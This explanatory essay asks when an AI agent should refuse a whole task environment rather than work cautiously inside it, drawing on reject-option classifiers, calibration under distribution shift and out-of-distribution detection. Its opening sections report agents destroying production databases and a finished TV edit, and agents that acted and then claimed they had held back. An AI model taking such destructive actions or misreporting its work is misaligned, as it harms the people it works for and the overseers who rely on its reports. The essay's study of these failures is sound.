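# When an AI system should refuse a whole task environment rather than operate cautiously in it

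## Refusing an environment and being careful inside one

An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools to run commands, edit files and change records. When a job looks dangerous or unfamiliar, the agent can accept it and take care over each action, or it can decline to work in that environment at all. Suppose a company asks an agent to move its billing records from an old database to a new one. The agent has production credentials, which are the passwords and keys to the live system the company uses to bill its customers. The move will take about 200 tool calls, or commands sent to outside software, and the developer never tested the agent on a system like this one. Nobody intends any harm, and most of the individual commands are routine database work.

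The task environment of this job is everything the agent works in during the job: both databases, the tools and permissions, the customers and staff whom a mistake would affect, and the length of the work. The wording of the request determines very little of this. The same 200 commands run on a throwaway copy of the records would belong to a different task environment, where a mistake would waste an afternoon. Agents do confuse the two. The Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) described how Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one and destroyed a database, which backups only partly restored.

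### Five responses

The agent can decline before starting. It runs no commands, and it tells the company that it will not do the migration and why.

The agent can also look without changing anything. It can read the table layouts, count the records, compare formats, and perhaps write a plan. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of whether agents hold back when they should, sorts tools into look-up tools that read data, verification tools that check a condition, and commit tools that change something. An agent that only looks uses no commit tools. Of the 541 tools in the benchmark's 42 simulated environments, 176 were commit tools, so about two thirds left the data unchanged.

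The company might restrict the agent's permissions by issuing credentials that can write to the new database but only read from the old one. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, requires an agreed "scope of autonomy". The scope can list the permitted tools, the maximum cost and the latest time, and must include a timer after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope. Since permissions are part of the task environment, restricting them changes the environment. An agent can therefore refuse the environment on offer and accept a more restricted one, which may well be the most useful form of refusal in ordinary work.

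An agent that checks or asks at each step keeps the full credentials but uses them carefully. It backs up a table before altering it, tests a command in a dry run, and asks the staff questions. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) describe this kind of pause as "informed abstention", in which the agent blocks its own next tool call, names what is missing, and then asks, makes one limited check, or hands over to a person. In their account, the agent refuses only the next step and not the task. However, OpenAI warns that users who must confirm trivial actions may start confirming everything by habit, and an employee would probably start doing so early in a run of 200 calls. The company's later *Our approach to the Model Spec* still expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while controlling side effects.

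An agent can also leave midway, for example by stopping for good at call 120 with part of the billing records in each database. Leaving midway and declining before starting both count as refusing the environment. Working with restricted permissions and checking each step count as being careful inside it. An agent that looks at the environment first may then do either.

A migration in February 2026 involved several of these responses. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev (alexeyondata) described using the agent Claude Code to move a small website onto the cloud service that also ran his course platform. The agent advised him to keep the two apart. He overruled it to save perhaps 5 to 10 dollars a month, and the agent went ahead. He was using Terraform, a program that builds and deletes cloud systems from a written description and keeps a file of what exists.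 That file was still on his old computer. Fortune (2026) traced the loss of the database to this small setup mistake, which made the automation misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete.

Without the file, Terraform began to build the whole platform again. Grigorev cancelled the run, told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and copied the old file across. The agent started using the old file, then proposed Terraform's destroy command as a cleaner way to finish. Grigorev thought this was logical and let the agent run it. The command deleted the live platform, including two and a half years of students' work, and the automatic backups. His agents now write plans, and he runs the commands himself.

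This is one man's account of one accident, and he takes the blame for it. Still, the agent had a doubt about the environment before it started and took the job anyway. A person was watching when it reached the command that caused the accident, and he approved the command because he misunderstood what it would act on. Checking a single command gives little protection when the checker is mistaken about the environment.

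### Terms for what can go wrong

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on a clear worktop but is then used on one with a vase. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral. The training data is compatible with all three, so the robot can't tell which is true by reasoning harder about what it has learned. The billing agent may have the same problem with a column of unexplained codes, which might mark closed accounts or customers with special prices.

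More testing before release helps, but it doesn't catch every failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a long-running model revealed new kinds of failure that the company's evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and used what it had learned to build new evaluations.

A safe fallback is an action or state known to be acceptable when the system does not know what to do. The usual choice is to do nothing, though the system can also hand the task over to a person. Plaut notes that a fallback can be safe and still achieve little. In the billing job, doing nothing is an excellent fallback before the first command, because the old database still works, but a poor one after 120 commands, because new invoices may be going into one database while payments go into the other.

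Plaut prefers the term "irreparable" to "irreversible" because people can sometimes make up for an error they cannot undo, as when a company refunds a customer it charged twice. Grigorev could not undo his deletion either, but the cloud provider's staff found a backup that he could not see and restored it 24 hours later, with 1,943,200 rows in a single table. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a worse outcome, in which an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished season and the show could not air.

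Exit cost is the harm or expense of stopping after work has begun. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models gives the example of a surgeon, who should decline an operation they have concerns about rather than stop partway through, because incomplete work can do more harm than finishing or never starting. Raising a doubt before the first command therefore helps the billing company more than raising the same doubt at call 120.

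False refusal is refusing a job that the system should have done. Anthropic tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe. If the agent wrongly declines the billing job, for example, the company stays on a database it wanted to leave, or an engineer does the migration by hand late at night.

### Four grounds for refusing

An agent may decline an environment because it is not competent there, even when nothing is wrong with the request or its purpose. Plaut cites a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues in which neural networks trained to detect pneumonia in one hospital's X-rays did worse on X-rays from other hospitals than on new ones from the original hospital. A hospital deciding whether to use such a network needs results from its own patients or, failing that, some measure of how much its images differ from the training images.

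Judging that an environment has a harmful purpose requires evidence about people's intentions. Anthropic contrasts a user who asks how to whittle a knife with one who asks how to whittle a knife in order to kill a sister. Claude should help the first user and refuse the second, although the task is the same. Data on how well Claude performs the task are irrelevant here, and greater competence would make the harm worse. Anthropic also allows Claude to stay wary for the rest of the conversation, even if the user claims to have been joking, so evidence of harmful intent is a reason to distrust the whole environment as well as the one request.

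Some tasks can't be done as specified. Liu and colleagues describe a user who wants an agent to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The agents they observed cancelled the flight first, then found no suitable alternative, leaving the user with neither flight. Checking the available seats first would have shown that the request couldn't be met.

*Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) distinguishes tasks that cannot be completed from tasks that an agent fails to complete. For a task τ, let f(τ) = 1 if the requirements and the available environment support a warranted completion, and 0 if they do not. Let c(τ, M, H) = 1 if the model M, running in its surrounding software H, actually succeeds, and 0 if it does not. When f = 1 and c = 0, a better agent might help. When f = 0, no agent can succeed, and the useful response is to name the obstacle. Some obstacles are visible at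 the outset, such as a missing prerequisite or conflicting requirements. In what the paper calls a trap, the input looks usable and the obstacle comes to light only during the work, so it gives the agent no reason to decline before starting.

The remaining ground for refusal is that nobody could tell whether the agent had done the job safely. Grigorev had daily backups before his accident but had never fully tested restoring from them, and a backup that will fail looks just like one that will work. He now has a program that restores a copy every night and runs a query on it. Overcoming this objection requires evidence that the work can be checked, which neither a more capable agent nor a clearer request provides. If the billing company has no independent totals to compare with the migrated records, all 200 calls could report success and nobody would know whether the job had been done safely.

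Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian describe a small version of this problem that they call a verification gap, where the agent cannot confirm the state of things before a step or cannot tell whether its last step worked. They recommend one limited check, then a handover if doubt remains. That suits a gap at one step, but if the environment holds no trustworthy record at all, the agent has nothing to check against and can only hand over the task. They also describe an authority gap, where the next step would commit the user to something the user has not approved. The agent can usually close that gap with one message, so it is more often a reason to ask the user than to refuse the environment.

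*Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey of abstention in language models by Wen, Yao and colleagues, covers three of the four grounds for refusal, but applies them to single answers. It scores each query from 0 to 1 on whether anyone can answer it, how confident the model is in its answer, and whether it agrees with human values. The system abstains fully if any score is 0 and answers if all are 1. In between, the designer decides how to combine the scores, and the system may abstain in part. High confidence therefore cannot make up for a forbidden purpose, and the same seems right for whole environments. The scheme leaves out the fourth ground, that nobody can verify the work, probably because a person who notices a chatbot's mistake can throw the answer away, while an agent's mistake stays in the database.

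### Two cases on the boundary

Suppose the billing agent accepts the migration and then refuses every action. No records move, just as if it had refused at the start, but the company believes the work is under way and the credentials stay live. If the agent fell silent, Liu and colleagues would not count this as abstention, because they require an explicit refusal or a request for clarification. They also found agents that carried out the critical action and then told the user they had held back. Anthropic wants Claude to be open about any part of a task that it is not doing. The stronger reason to call this agent cautious, and not a refuser, is that it never withdrew. It faces up to 200 separate decisions, and one wrong approval can do the damage, whereas an agent that declines at the start decides only once.

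An agent that accepts the job but only reads has still entered the environment, though with narrow permissions, and reading can have effects even if no record changes. OpenAI counts a web request that contains sensitive user data as a side effect, and gives the example of a page where the assistant is invited to put a user's social security number into a web address. Billing records hold names and payment details, and a heavy query can slow a live system. If the company asked only for a report on the old database, reading is the entire job, and the danger is that somebody acts on a wrong report. If it asked for the migration, the agent has to enter and read to find out whether the codes are unexplained or the totals missing.

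An agent deciding whether to refuse a task environment can learn some of the relevant facts before it runs its first command. It can learn the rest only once it is working inside the environment, when stopping may already have drawbacks. The question is what the environment must be like, and what the agent must be able to know about it in advance, for declining the whole job to be better than accepting it and taking care over each step.

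## Declining one case at a time: the reject option

The simplest way for a machine to be careful inside an environment is to answer the cases it is sure of and decline the rest. Researchers have studied this since the 1950s, mostly for classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories, such as chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". A reject option lets a classifier return no answer on an input, for a stated penalty. If reject options worked equally well everywhere, a classifier would rarely need to refuse an environment for lack of competence, because it could decline the inputs it couldn't handle.

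Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi (2019), in *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate*, credit C. K. Chow with starting the formal analysis of the reject option. Chow derived the optimal rule in 1957 and in 1970 showed how the error and rejection rates depend on each other.

### Chow's rule

Let a correct answer cost 0, a wrong answer 1 and a rejection c. For a given input, let p be the probability of the most likely class. If the classifier answers with that class, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is 1 − p. Any other class is less likely to be right and so costs more. Rejecting costs c whatever the truth is. Answering is therefore the cheaper choice when 1 − p is below c, which gives the rule:

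answer if p ≥ 1 − c, and otherwise reject.

When p equals 1 − c, both choices have the same expected loss. The total loss is the sum of the losses on individual cases, and a decision on one case does not affect the next, so choosing the option with the lower expected loss each time also gives the lowest average loss.

Suppose c = 0.2 and there are two classes. The classifier should report pneumonia when its probability is at least 0.8, report no pneumonia when it is at most 0.2, and reject in between. At a probability of 0.9, answering has an expected loss of 0.1, which is less than c, so the classifier should answer. At 0.7 the expected loss is 0.3, so it should reject. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, point out that the exact probability often doesn't matter, since the decision is the same at 0.88 as at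 0.96. The rule can therefore tolerate quite large errors in the probabilities, as long as they don't move a case across a threshold.

Missing a pneumonia is usually worse than raising a false alarm. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) covers the general case, in which the classifier rejects when the expected loss of its best answer exceeds the loss assigned to rejection. If a missed pneumonia has a loss of 1, a false alarm 0.5 and a rejection 0.2, the classifier can report pneumonia when its probability is at least 0.6 but can rule it out only when the probability is 0.2 or less.

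### Coverage and limits on rejection

Coverage is the share of cases on which the classifier answers. Rejecting more cases lowers coverage and normally lowers the error rate among the answers that remain, which researchers call the selective risk. Suppose 100 X-rays fall into four groups, with 40 at p = 0.98, 30 at 0.90, 20 at 0.75 and 10 at 0.55. With c = 0.2, the classifier has these choices:

| Cases answered | Coverage | Expected errors | Error rate among answers | Total cost |
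|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 13.3 | 13.3% | 13.3 |
| p of 0.75 or more | 90% | 8.8 | 9.8% | 10.8 |
| p of 0.90 or more | 70% | 3.8 | 5.4% | 9.8 |
| p of 0.98 or more | 40% | 0.8 | 2.0% | 12.8 |
| None | 0% | 0 | none | 20.0 |

Chow's threshold of 0.8 produces 70% coverage, the choice with the lowest combined loss from errors and rejections. The hospital could reduce the error rate to 2%, but it would have to reject 30 more cases to avoid three errors.

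Some users can't say how bad a rejection is compared with an error, for example because they count errors in patients harmed and rejections in staff hours. They can instead set a maximum error rate and ask for the highest coverage, or set a minimum coverage and ask for the lowest error rate. Franc and colleagues proved that both of these versions lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's, which assigns a loss to rejection. The classifier ranks cases by expected loss and rejects those above a cut-off, choosing randomly for cases exactly at the cut-off if necessary.

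Shekhar and colleagues study a cap on the rejection rate, which suits situations where the main limit is how fast people can process rejected cases. If the only radiologist has time for 10 of the 100 X-rays, the classifier should hand over the 10 at p = 0.55. It then answers the 20 at 0.75, although answering each of them has an expected loss of 0.25 and rejecting it would have a loss of only 0.2. A cap also means that a classifier allowed to reject at most 10% of cases can't refuse an unfamiliar hospital, however badly it performs there.

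### Handing the case to a person

Somebody usually has to deal with a rejected case. If a radiologist reads it, the loss from rejection, c, is the chance that the radiologist is wrong plus the loss from their time and the delay. If the radiologist is right in 95% of cases and their time and the delay add 0.05, c is 0.10 and the classifier should answer only when its confidence is at least 0.90. If the radiologist is tired and the queue is long, accuracy might fall to 90% and time and delay might add 0.15. Then c is 0.25 and the threshold drops to 0.75, so the classifier should answer more cases itself.

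The expected loss from handing over an X-ray can also differ from one image to the next, because a faint shadow that is hard for the classifier may be hard for the radiologist too. If the radiologist would be right 70% of the time on such an image, handing it over has an expected loss of 0.35, including the reading time. A classifier with p = 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.30 if it answers, so answering is slightly better.

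Deferral also weakens the assumption that decisions do not affect one another, because each rejected case lengthens the queue and makes the next one wait longer. This matters most at an unfamiliar hospital, where a classifier that reliably detected cases beyond its competence might defer nearly all of them at once. Plaut accepts that asking for help becomes unworkable when there are too many agents for each supervisor, but argues that in high-stakes work people should not deploy agents they cannot at least partly supervise. A hospital that couldn't staff the queue would do better not to use the classifier.

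### A confident model at a new hospital

Suppose a diagnostic model was accurate where its developers trained it. At a new hospital, it assigns 95% confidence to every case but is right only 60% of the time. A rejection still carries a loss of 0.2, so the confidence threshold is 0.8 and the model answers every case. Its expected loss is 0.4 per case, compared with 0.2 if it rejected them all. Over 1,000 patients it makes 400 errors, while its confidence scores would imply only 50.

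Chow's derivation is still correct, but it uses the true probability that an answer is right, and the model has only its own estimate. Let s be the confidence the model reports, and let a(s) be the share of answers at that confidence that are right in the current environment. The model should compare a(s) with 1 − c, but it can only compare s. Case-by-case caution fails here because it depends on confidence scores that are no longer accurate in the new environment. A stricter threshold doesn't help either, because any threshold up to 0.95 accepts every case and any higher one rejects every case. The only way to do better is to refuse the hospital.

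The answer changes if the model is still more confident on the cases it is more likely to get right. Suppose it reports 0.99 on half the cases and is right on 85% of them, and reports 0.91 on the other half and is right on 35%. Average confidence is still 95% and accuracy is still 60%. But with the threshold at 0.95, the model answers the first half at an average loss of 0.15 and rejects the rest at a loss of 0.2 each, for an overall average of 0.175. That is slightly better than refusing the hospital. However, choosing the right threshold takes more information than the model's confidence scores provide.

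Real classifiers show both kinds of failure. The pneumonia study mentioned earlier, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. It scored each network by its AUC, the chance that the network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without. Guessing scores 0.5. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) scored 0.931 on new images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

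Much of the higher score came from recognising which hospital an image came from. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of those from the NIH, and sorting the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Zech and colleagues tested this explanation by varying the hospitals' pneumonia rates in the training data. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 and 0.641. Choosing between these two networks by their scores at the training hospitals would have favoured the one that did worse in Indiana.

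The networks' probabilities were also poorly calibrated at new hospitals. A calibration slope compares actual risk with predicted risk and should be near 1. The slopes ranged from 0.047, for a network moved from Mount Sinai to the NIH, to 10.4, for one moved the other way. Two of the five comparisons between hospitals showed no significant drop in AUC, but the Indiana images included only 39 pneumonia cases, so the study could easily have missed a moderate drop.

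A more recent pneumonia result comes closer to the imaginary hospital. *NeuroPlast*, a paper on a new component for neural networks, describes a model trained on children's X-rays from Guangzhou. Its accuracy fell from 97.9% to 79.5% on images from Qatar and Bangladesh, where it caught 99.4% of the pneumonia cases but cleared only 59.4% of the normal images. With c = 0.2, the expected loss from answering everything would be 0.205 per case, about the same as from rejecting everything. About half of these images showed pneumonia. If only 1% did, as in Indiana, the same model would be right about 60% of the time. Its AUC was still 0.949, so a hospital with some labelled X-rays of its own could probably move the threshold and keep much of the model's value.

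Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, found the same pattern across a dozen findings. They trained two models on NIH images and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. The models still ranked cases fairly well at the new hospitals, and better than before in Hanoi, but their thresholds no longer worked. At Stanford, one model's detection rate for edema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, although its AUC for edema was still above 0.82.

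Chapagai and colleagues also measured how much case-by-case caution would help. In Hanoi, 56.6% of that model's positive findings were false, and keeping only the more confident half cut this to 42.1%. This helps, but a hospital with c = 0.2 would want the figure below 20%. The move to Hanoi can't explain all of these errors, since the false share was even higher on the model's home data, at 63.6%, perhaps partly because the NIH labels are less reliable. The researchers then added a warning signal based on whether the model's heat map of important pixels fell on the chest. The weight they had fitted for this signal on the home data had the wrong sign for Hanoi, so adding the signal made error detection there worse.

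Developers can try to correct a model's confidence before using it in a new environment, but the evidence that this works is mixed. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) rescaled the confidence of two X-ray models using 202 images from the original dataset, then moved the models between American datasets. The models had been underconfident on the original data, so the correction raised their confidence, including their average confidence in wrong answers in all four settings tested. In *Breast Ultrasound AI Under Dataset Shift*, the same technique improved calibration more on outside data than on the original data.

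How confidently a model fails also depends on its design. In *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, one model averaged about 98% confidence on outside scans where it failed completely. Two others averaged between 41% and 46% on their complete failures, so rejecting cases below 80% confidence would probably have caught most of those failures. The size of the shift matters too. For the satellite-image models in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), the benefit of dropping the least confident 10% of cases shrank to nothing as the shift grew, and for the most overconfident models, doing so did harm.

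Thresholds with a wide safety margin can still work on a new dataset. *CARE* (2026) tested a system that limits omissions in medical summaries, and transferred its thresholds from one dataset to another 20 times. The failure rate stayed within the 15% limit in 19 of the transfers and reached 15.5% in the other. Failure rates on the original datasets had been well below the limit, and this margin absorbed much of the effect of the change in data. But the mathematical guarantee no longer applied after the transfer, so nobody could have known beforehand that the margin would be wide enough.

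The new hospital can learn a lot by testing the model on 20 labelled local cases. A model that is right 60% of the time will get about 12 right, while one that is right 80% of the time would get 12 or fewer right only about 3% of the time. Without labelled cases, the hospital needs some other sign of trouble, such as a warning from an OOD detector. PQ learning, a formal model in which the learner may reject individual test points, uses unlabelled cases from the new environment for this purpose.

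### Chat models that are overconfident but still informative

A language model also produces something like a confidence score. It gives every possible next token, or piece of text, a probability, so on a multiple-choice question the probability of the chosen letter can serve as its confidence. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 15 chat models on five sets of questions, using 642,210 prompts. Most of the models gave probabilities above 0.95 even when they were right only 60% of the time, which is almost exactly the situation at the imaginary hospital. The more accurate models were no better calibrated than the others.

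The probabilities still helped to tell right answers from wrong ones. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a model that always reports 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. These are poor probabilities, but a threshold between them would catch every error. An earlier version of the study, with 14 models, measured how often a right answer got a higher probability than a wrong one. The results ranged from 51.8% for Falcon 7B, a small and weak model, to 85.5% for GPT-4 Turbo, and more accurate models generally did better.

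Plaut and colleagues then let the models abstain. A correct answer earned 1 point, an abstention earned 0, and a wrong answer lost 1 point in one version and 2 in another. With a 2-point penalty, a model should answer when it has at least a two-thirds chance of being right, which corresponds to c = 1/3 in Chow's rule. The hospital's c of 0.2 would correspond to a 4-point penalty. For each model, they picked the threshold that scored best on 20 labelled questions, rather than trusting the reported probabilities.

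Under the 2-point penalty, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 60.0 to 65.2 points per 100 questions, and Llama 3 70B's rose from 35.2 to 46.5. Falcon 7B's rose from −112.9 to −2.7, almost certainly because it abstained on nearly every question. In effect, the 20 questions had shown that Falcon should refuse the whole exam.

The study therefore supports case-by-case caution when confidence still ranks the cases by how likely the system is to be right and someone has a few labelled examples from the same environment. It doesn't support applying Chow's rule to the reported probabilities. It also doesn't show that a threshold set in one environment will work in another, because Plaut and colleagues drew the 20 questions from the same pool as the test questions.

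Even how well confidence ranked the answers depended on the questions. On WinoGrande, a set of sentences with deliberately confusing gaps to fill, the models' confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 57.9% of the time on average. The models were about as accurate there as on the other sets, so accuracy alone didn't show that their confidence was much less useful.

The newest models in the study date from 2024, and the study excluded OpenAI's reasoning models because the company did not release their token probabilities. An agent could instead rate its own planned actions, but those ratings may be unreliable. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found that chat models were significantly more confident in their own answers than in identical answers supplied by a user.

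To set a threshold for the billing agent, someone would need trial commands with known correct results, perhaps run on a copy of the database. Even then, Chow's rule would fit the job poorly because a wrong command can change the records that the next command uses, whereas a wrong answer about one X-ray doesn't change the next patient's X-ray.

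## Telling that a whole environment is unfamiliar

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection methods can flag inputs or situations unlike the training data, even when a system's confidence can't be trusted and there are no labelled cases to test it on. Most score one input at a time. But a decision to refuse an environment concerns all of its inputs, so it can be based on evidence that no single input provides.

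### Scoring one input

The simplest common detector flags an input when a classifier's highest probability for any answer is low. Chow's rule uses the same number, so this detector also fails at the imaginary hospital, where the model is equally confident about every case.

Another kind of detector measures distance from the training data. Before a neural network answers, it turns the input into a long list of numbers, its features. The detector computes the average features μ_c of each class c in the training data, and a matrix Σ that describes how the features vary around those averages. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the usual score for an input with features e(x), which is its squared Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class:

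the smallest value, over all classes c, of (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ.

The matrix scales each gap by how much the training data normally vary in that direction, so a gap of 5 is large if the standard deviation is 1 but small if it is 10.

Developers can also train several models on the same data from different random starting points and compare their answers. Training pushes the models towards the same answers on familiar inputs, but their answers may differ on unfamiliar ones. If three of five models predict pneumonia and two don't, the detector gives the image a high score.

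Researchers usually grade detectors by AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the pneumonia studies. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one.

### What pooling adds

Suppose a detector's scores on familiar X-rays follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At a new hospital the curve has the same shape, but its mean is 0.2. If we draw one score at random from each hospital, the new hospital's score minus the familiar one has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The new hospital's score is therefore higher with probability Φ(0.2/1.41), or about 0.56, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is the AUROC, and it is only slightly better than the 0.5 expected by chance, so the score of a single image is very weak evidence of which hospital it came from.

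The mean of n independent scores varies much less, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. For 400 images this is 0.05, so a shift of 0.2 is four standard deviations (a z-score of 4). If nothing had changed, a mean that high would occur about three times in 100,000. The last column below assumes a test with a 5% false alarm rate.

| Images pooled | Expected z-score | Chance of detecting the shift |
|---|---|---|
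| 1 | 0.2 | 7% |
| 25 | 1 | 26% |
| 100 | 2 | 64% |
| 400 | 4 | 99% |

The calculation is valid only if the observations are independent. If the 400 images came from 20 patients and each patient's images were nearly identical, the set would count as about 20 observations and the expected z-score would be 0.9.

In practice, a test has to work when nobody knows in advance which score will shift. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, altered pictures of digits and everyday objects, for example by rotating them, adding noise or removing most of one class. Their best method ran the old and new pictures through an ordinary classifier and compared the two sets of output probabilities, one class at a time. Averaged over all the alterations, it detected the change 19% of the time with 10 pictures, 47% with 100 and 79% with 10,000. It caught 54% of large changes with only 20 pictures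 but needed 10,000 to catch the same share of small ones.

Pooling can also hide a danger that affects only a few cases. Suppose one X-ray in 100 comes from a faulty scanner that shifts the score by 2 standard deviations. The hospital's mean moves by only 0.02 standard deviations, and it would take 40,000 images to reach a z-score of 4. A detector that scores each image separately does much better, with an AUROC of 0.92 for the faulty ones. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports the same problem with language-model agents. Averaging the steps of an agent's run into one summary diluted the abnormal steps so much that the detectors scored below 0.70 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that counts both missed anomalies and false alarms. A version that compared the run with its intended task reached about 0.82, but performed poorly on runs in other formats.

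### Somebody has to look first

A pooled test can't produce a result until somebody has observed the environment. At a hospital, the only drawback may be the time this takes. The staff can run the model silently on 400 X-rays while radiologists read them as usual, and no patient's treatment depends on the model's output. The billing agent can read 400 customer records with a single query before it changes any of them. That sample could reveal strange formats or an unusual mix of accounts, but it couldn't show how the old database behaves when the agent starts writing to it.

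Some changes appear only when the system acts. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting anomalies step by step in the runs of trained agents, handles these separately. It can add a sensor fault to a stored recording, but it has to introduce a fault in the agent's actions, or in how the world responds to them, during a live run. This is because the situations the agent reaches depend on how it reacts to the fault.

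Once a system is operating, a monitor can test each new observation as it arrives. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a betting game. The monitor guesses how the data may have changed and bets part of its pot on the guess. The pot grows when the next observation fits the guess better than a fixed set of reference examples does, and shrinks when it fits worse. If nothing has changed, no betting strategy should gain on average, so a growing pot is evidence of a shift. With an alarm threshold of 1,000, false alarms come at least about 1,000 observations apart on average. This guarantee is exact only as the reference set grows without limit, but 30 examples were enough in the paper's experiments.

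A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays true ones. During that delay the system is still working in the changed environment, and each observation may be a patient it has treated or a record it has altered. In a job of 200 commands, a monitor that needs to observe 150 would give its warning when stopping is already disruptive.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

Rabanser and colleagues also found shifts that did no harm. They trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one side and tested it on photographs taken from the other. Their test correctly detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new photographs. They even found a shift between the official training and test halves of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, because the sixes in the training half lean slightly to the right. Anyone who refused an environment whenever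 such a test found a shift would have refused both.

Zhou and colleagues monitored clinical notes drafted by an AI tool at the University of California, San Francisco, and detected a change. A software update had caused it, and many of the rheumatologists who used the tool thought the notes had improved. An alarm about the change would have been correct, but it would have been a poor reason to switch the tool off.

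Mistaking an unfamiliar environment for a familiar one is worse than the reverse. Suppose the code "3" marks a closed account in every database the billing agent has worked on, but marks a customer with a special price in this one. The records look familiar, so the agent handles them wrongly. No test on unlabelled records can detect this, because only the code's meaning has changed. Someone has to tell the agent what the code means or check a few of its results.

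Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, studied language models that choose from a fixed list of options, for example to route a customer's message. They found that some inputs far from the reference data were easy, while the models confidently gave wrong answers to some knowledge questions that resembled it. They therefore left distance from the reference data out of their estimate of the risk of error. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, add that the same shift can come from a real change in the population or from a fault in the software that prepares the data. If the cause is a software fault, repairing it may be enough.

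A few labels can often show whether a shift matters. Rabanser and colleagues train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, then have a person label the inputs it most confidently calls new. If the original model gets those wrong, the shift is probably harmful. This required labels for 0.1% to 1% of the images in the sample. An alarm is therefore often a reason to delay the job while a person labels some cases, and to refuse only if the model does badly on them or nobody can label them.

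### A test for harmful shift

When there are no labels at all, it is still possible to find out whether the training data determine the answers in the new environment. Two of Plaut's coffee robots, for example, could make coffee equally well in training and then treat the vase differently. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, turned this idea into a test called the Detectron. A covariate shift is a change in the inputs that leaves the correct answer to each input unchanged. The test works as follows:

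1. Start with the deployed classifier and a small unlabelled sample from the new environment, say 20 cases.
2. Train another classifier of the same type to get the training data right and, as far as it can, to contradict the deployed one on the 20 new cases. Each training case has a weight of 1 and each new case a weight of 1/21, so contradicting all 20 is worth less than getting one more training case right.
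3. Set aside the new cases on which the two disagree, and train another classifier to contradict the deployed one on the rest. Stop after five classifiers at most, and record the share of cases set aside.
4. Do the same with 100 samples of 20 unseen cases from the original environment, to see how much disagreement is normal.
5. Raise an alarm if the new sample produced more disagreement than 95 of those 100.

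If the new cases are like the old ones, a classifier that gets the training data right can rarely disagree with the deployed model on them. When such a classifier can disagree often, the training data don't determine the answers to the new cases. The deployed model might still be right, but its training gives little reason to think so.

Given 10 tissue images from new hospitals, the Detectron detected the shift 97% of the time, while the output-comparison method that had worked best for Rabanser and colleagues detected it 16% of the time. On records of heart patients from other hospitals, the better of two versions of the Detectron detected the shift 45% of the time with 10 patients and every time with 50. The deployed models had lost a lot of accuracy on these datasets, so the shifts were harmful.

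It is less clear how often such a test would flag a harmless shift. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, point out that the earlier tests offer no guarantee against this and need the training data. Their own method, D3M, needs no training data once the model is in use. It draws many slightly different versions of the model's last layer and measures how far the answers from the most divergent version differ from the model's usual answers. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the shift, D3M flags harmful shifts and resists flagging harmless ones.

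Ginsberg and colleagues also worry that if a model passes the Detectron test at hospitals B and C but not at D, patients at D may get worse care. A model trained on pictures of light-skinned celebrities quickly set off the alarm when shown people with darker skin. Refusing to use the model on them may be right for now, but it leaves them without a working model until someone collects better data.

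### The moved coin

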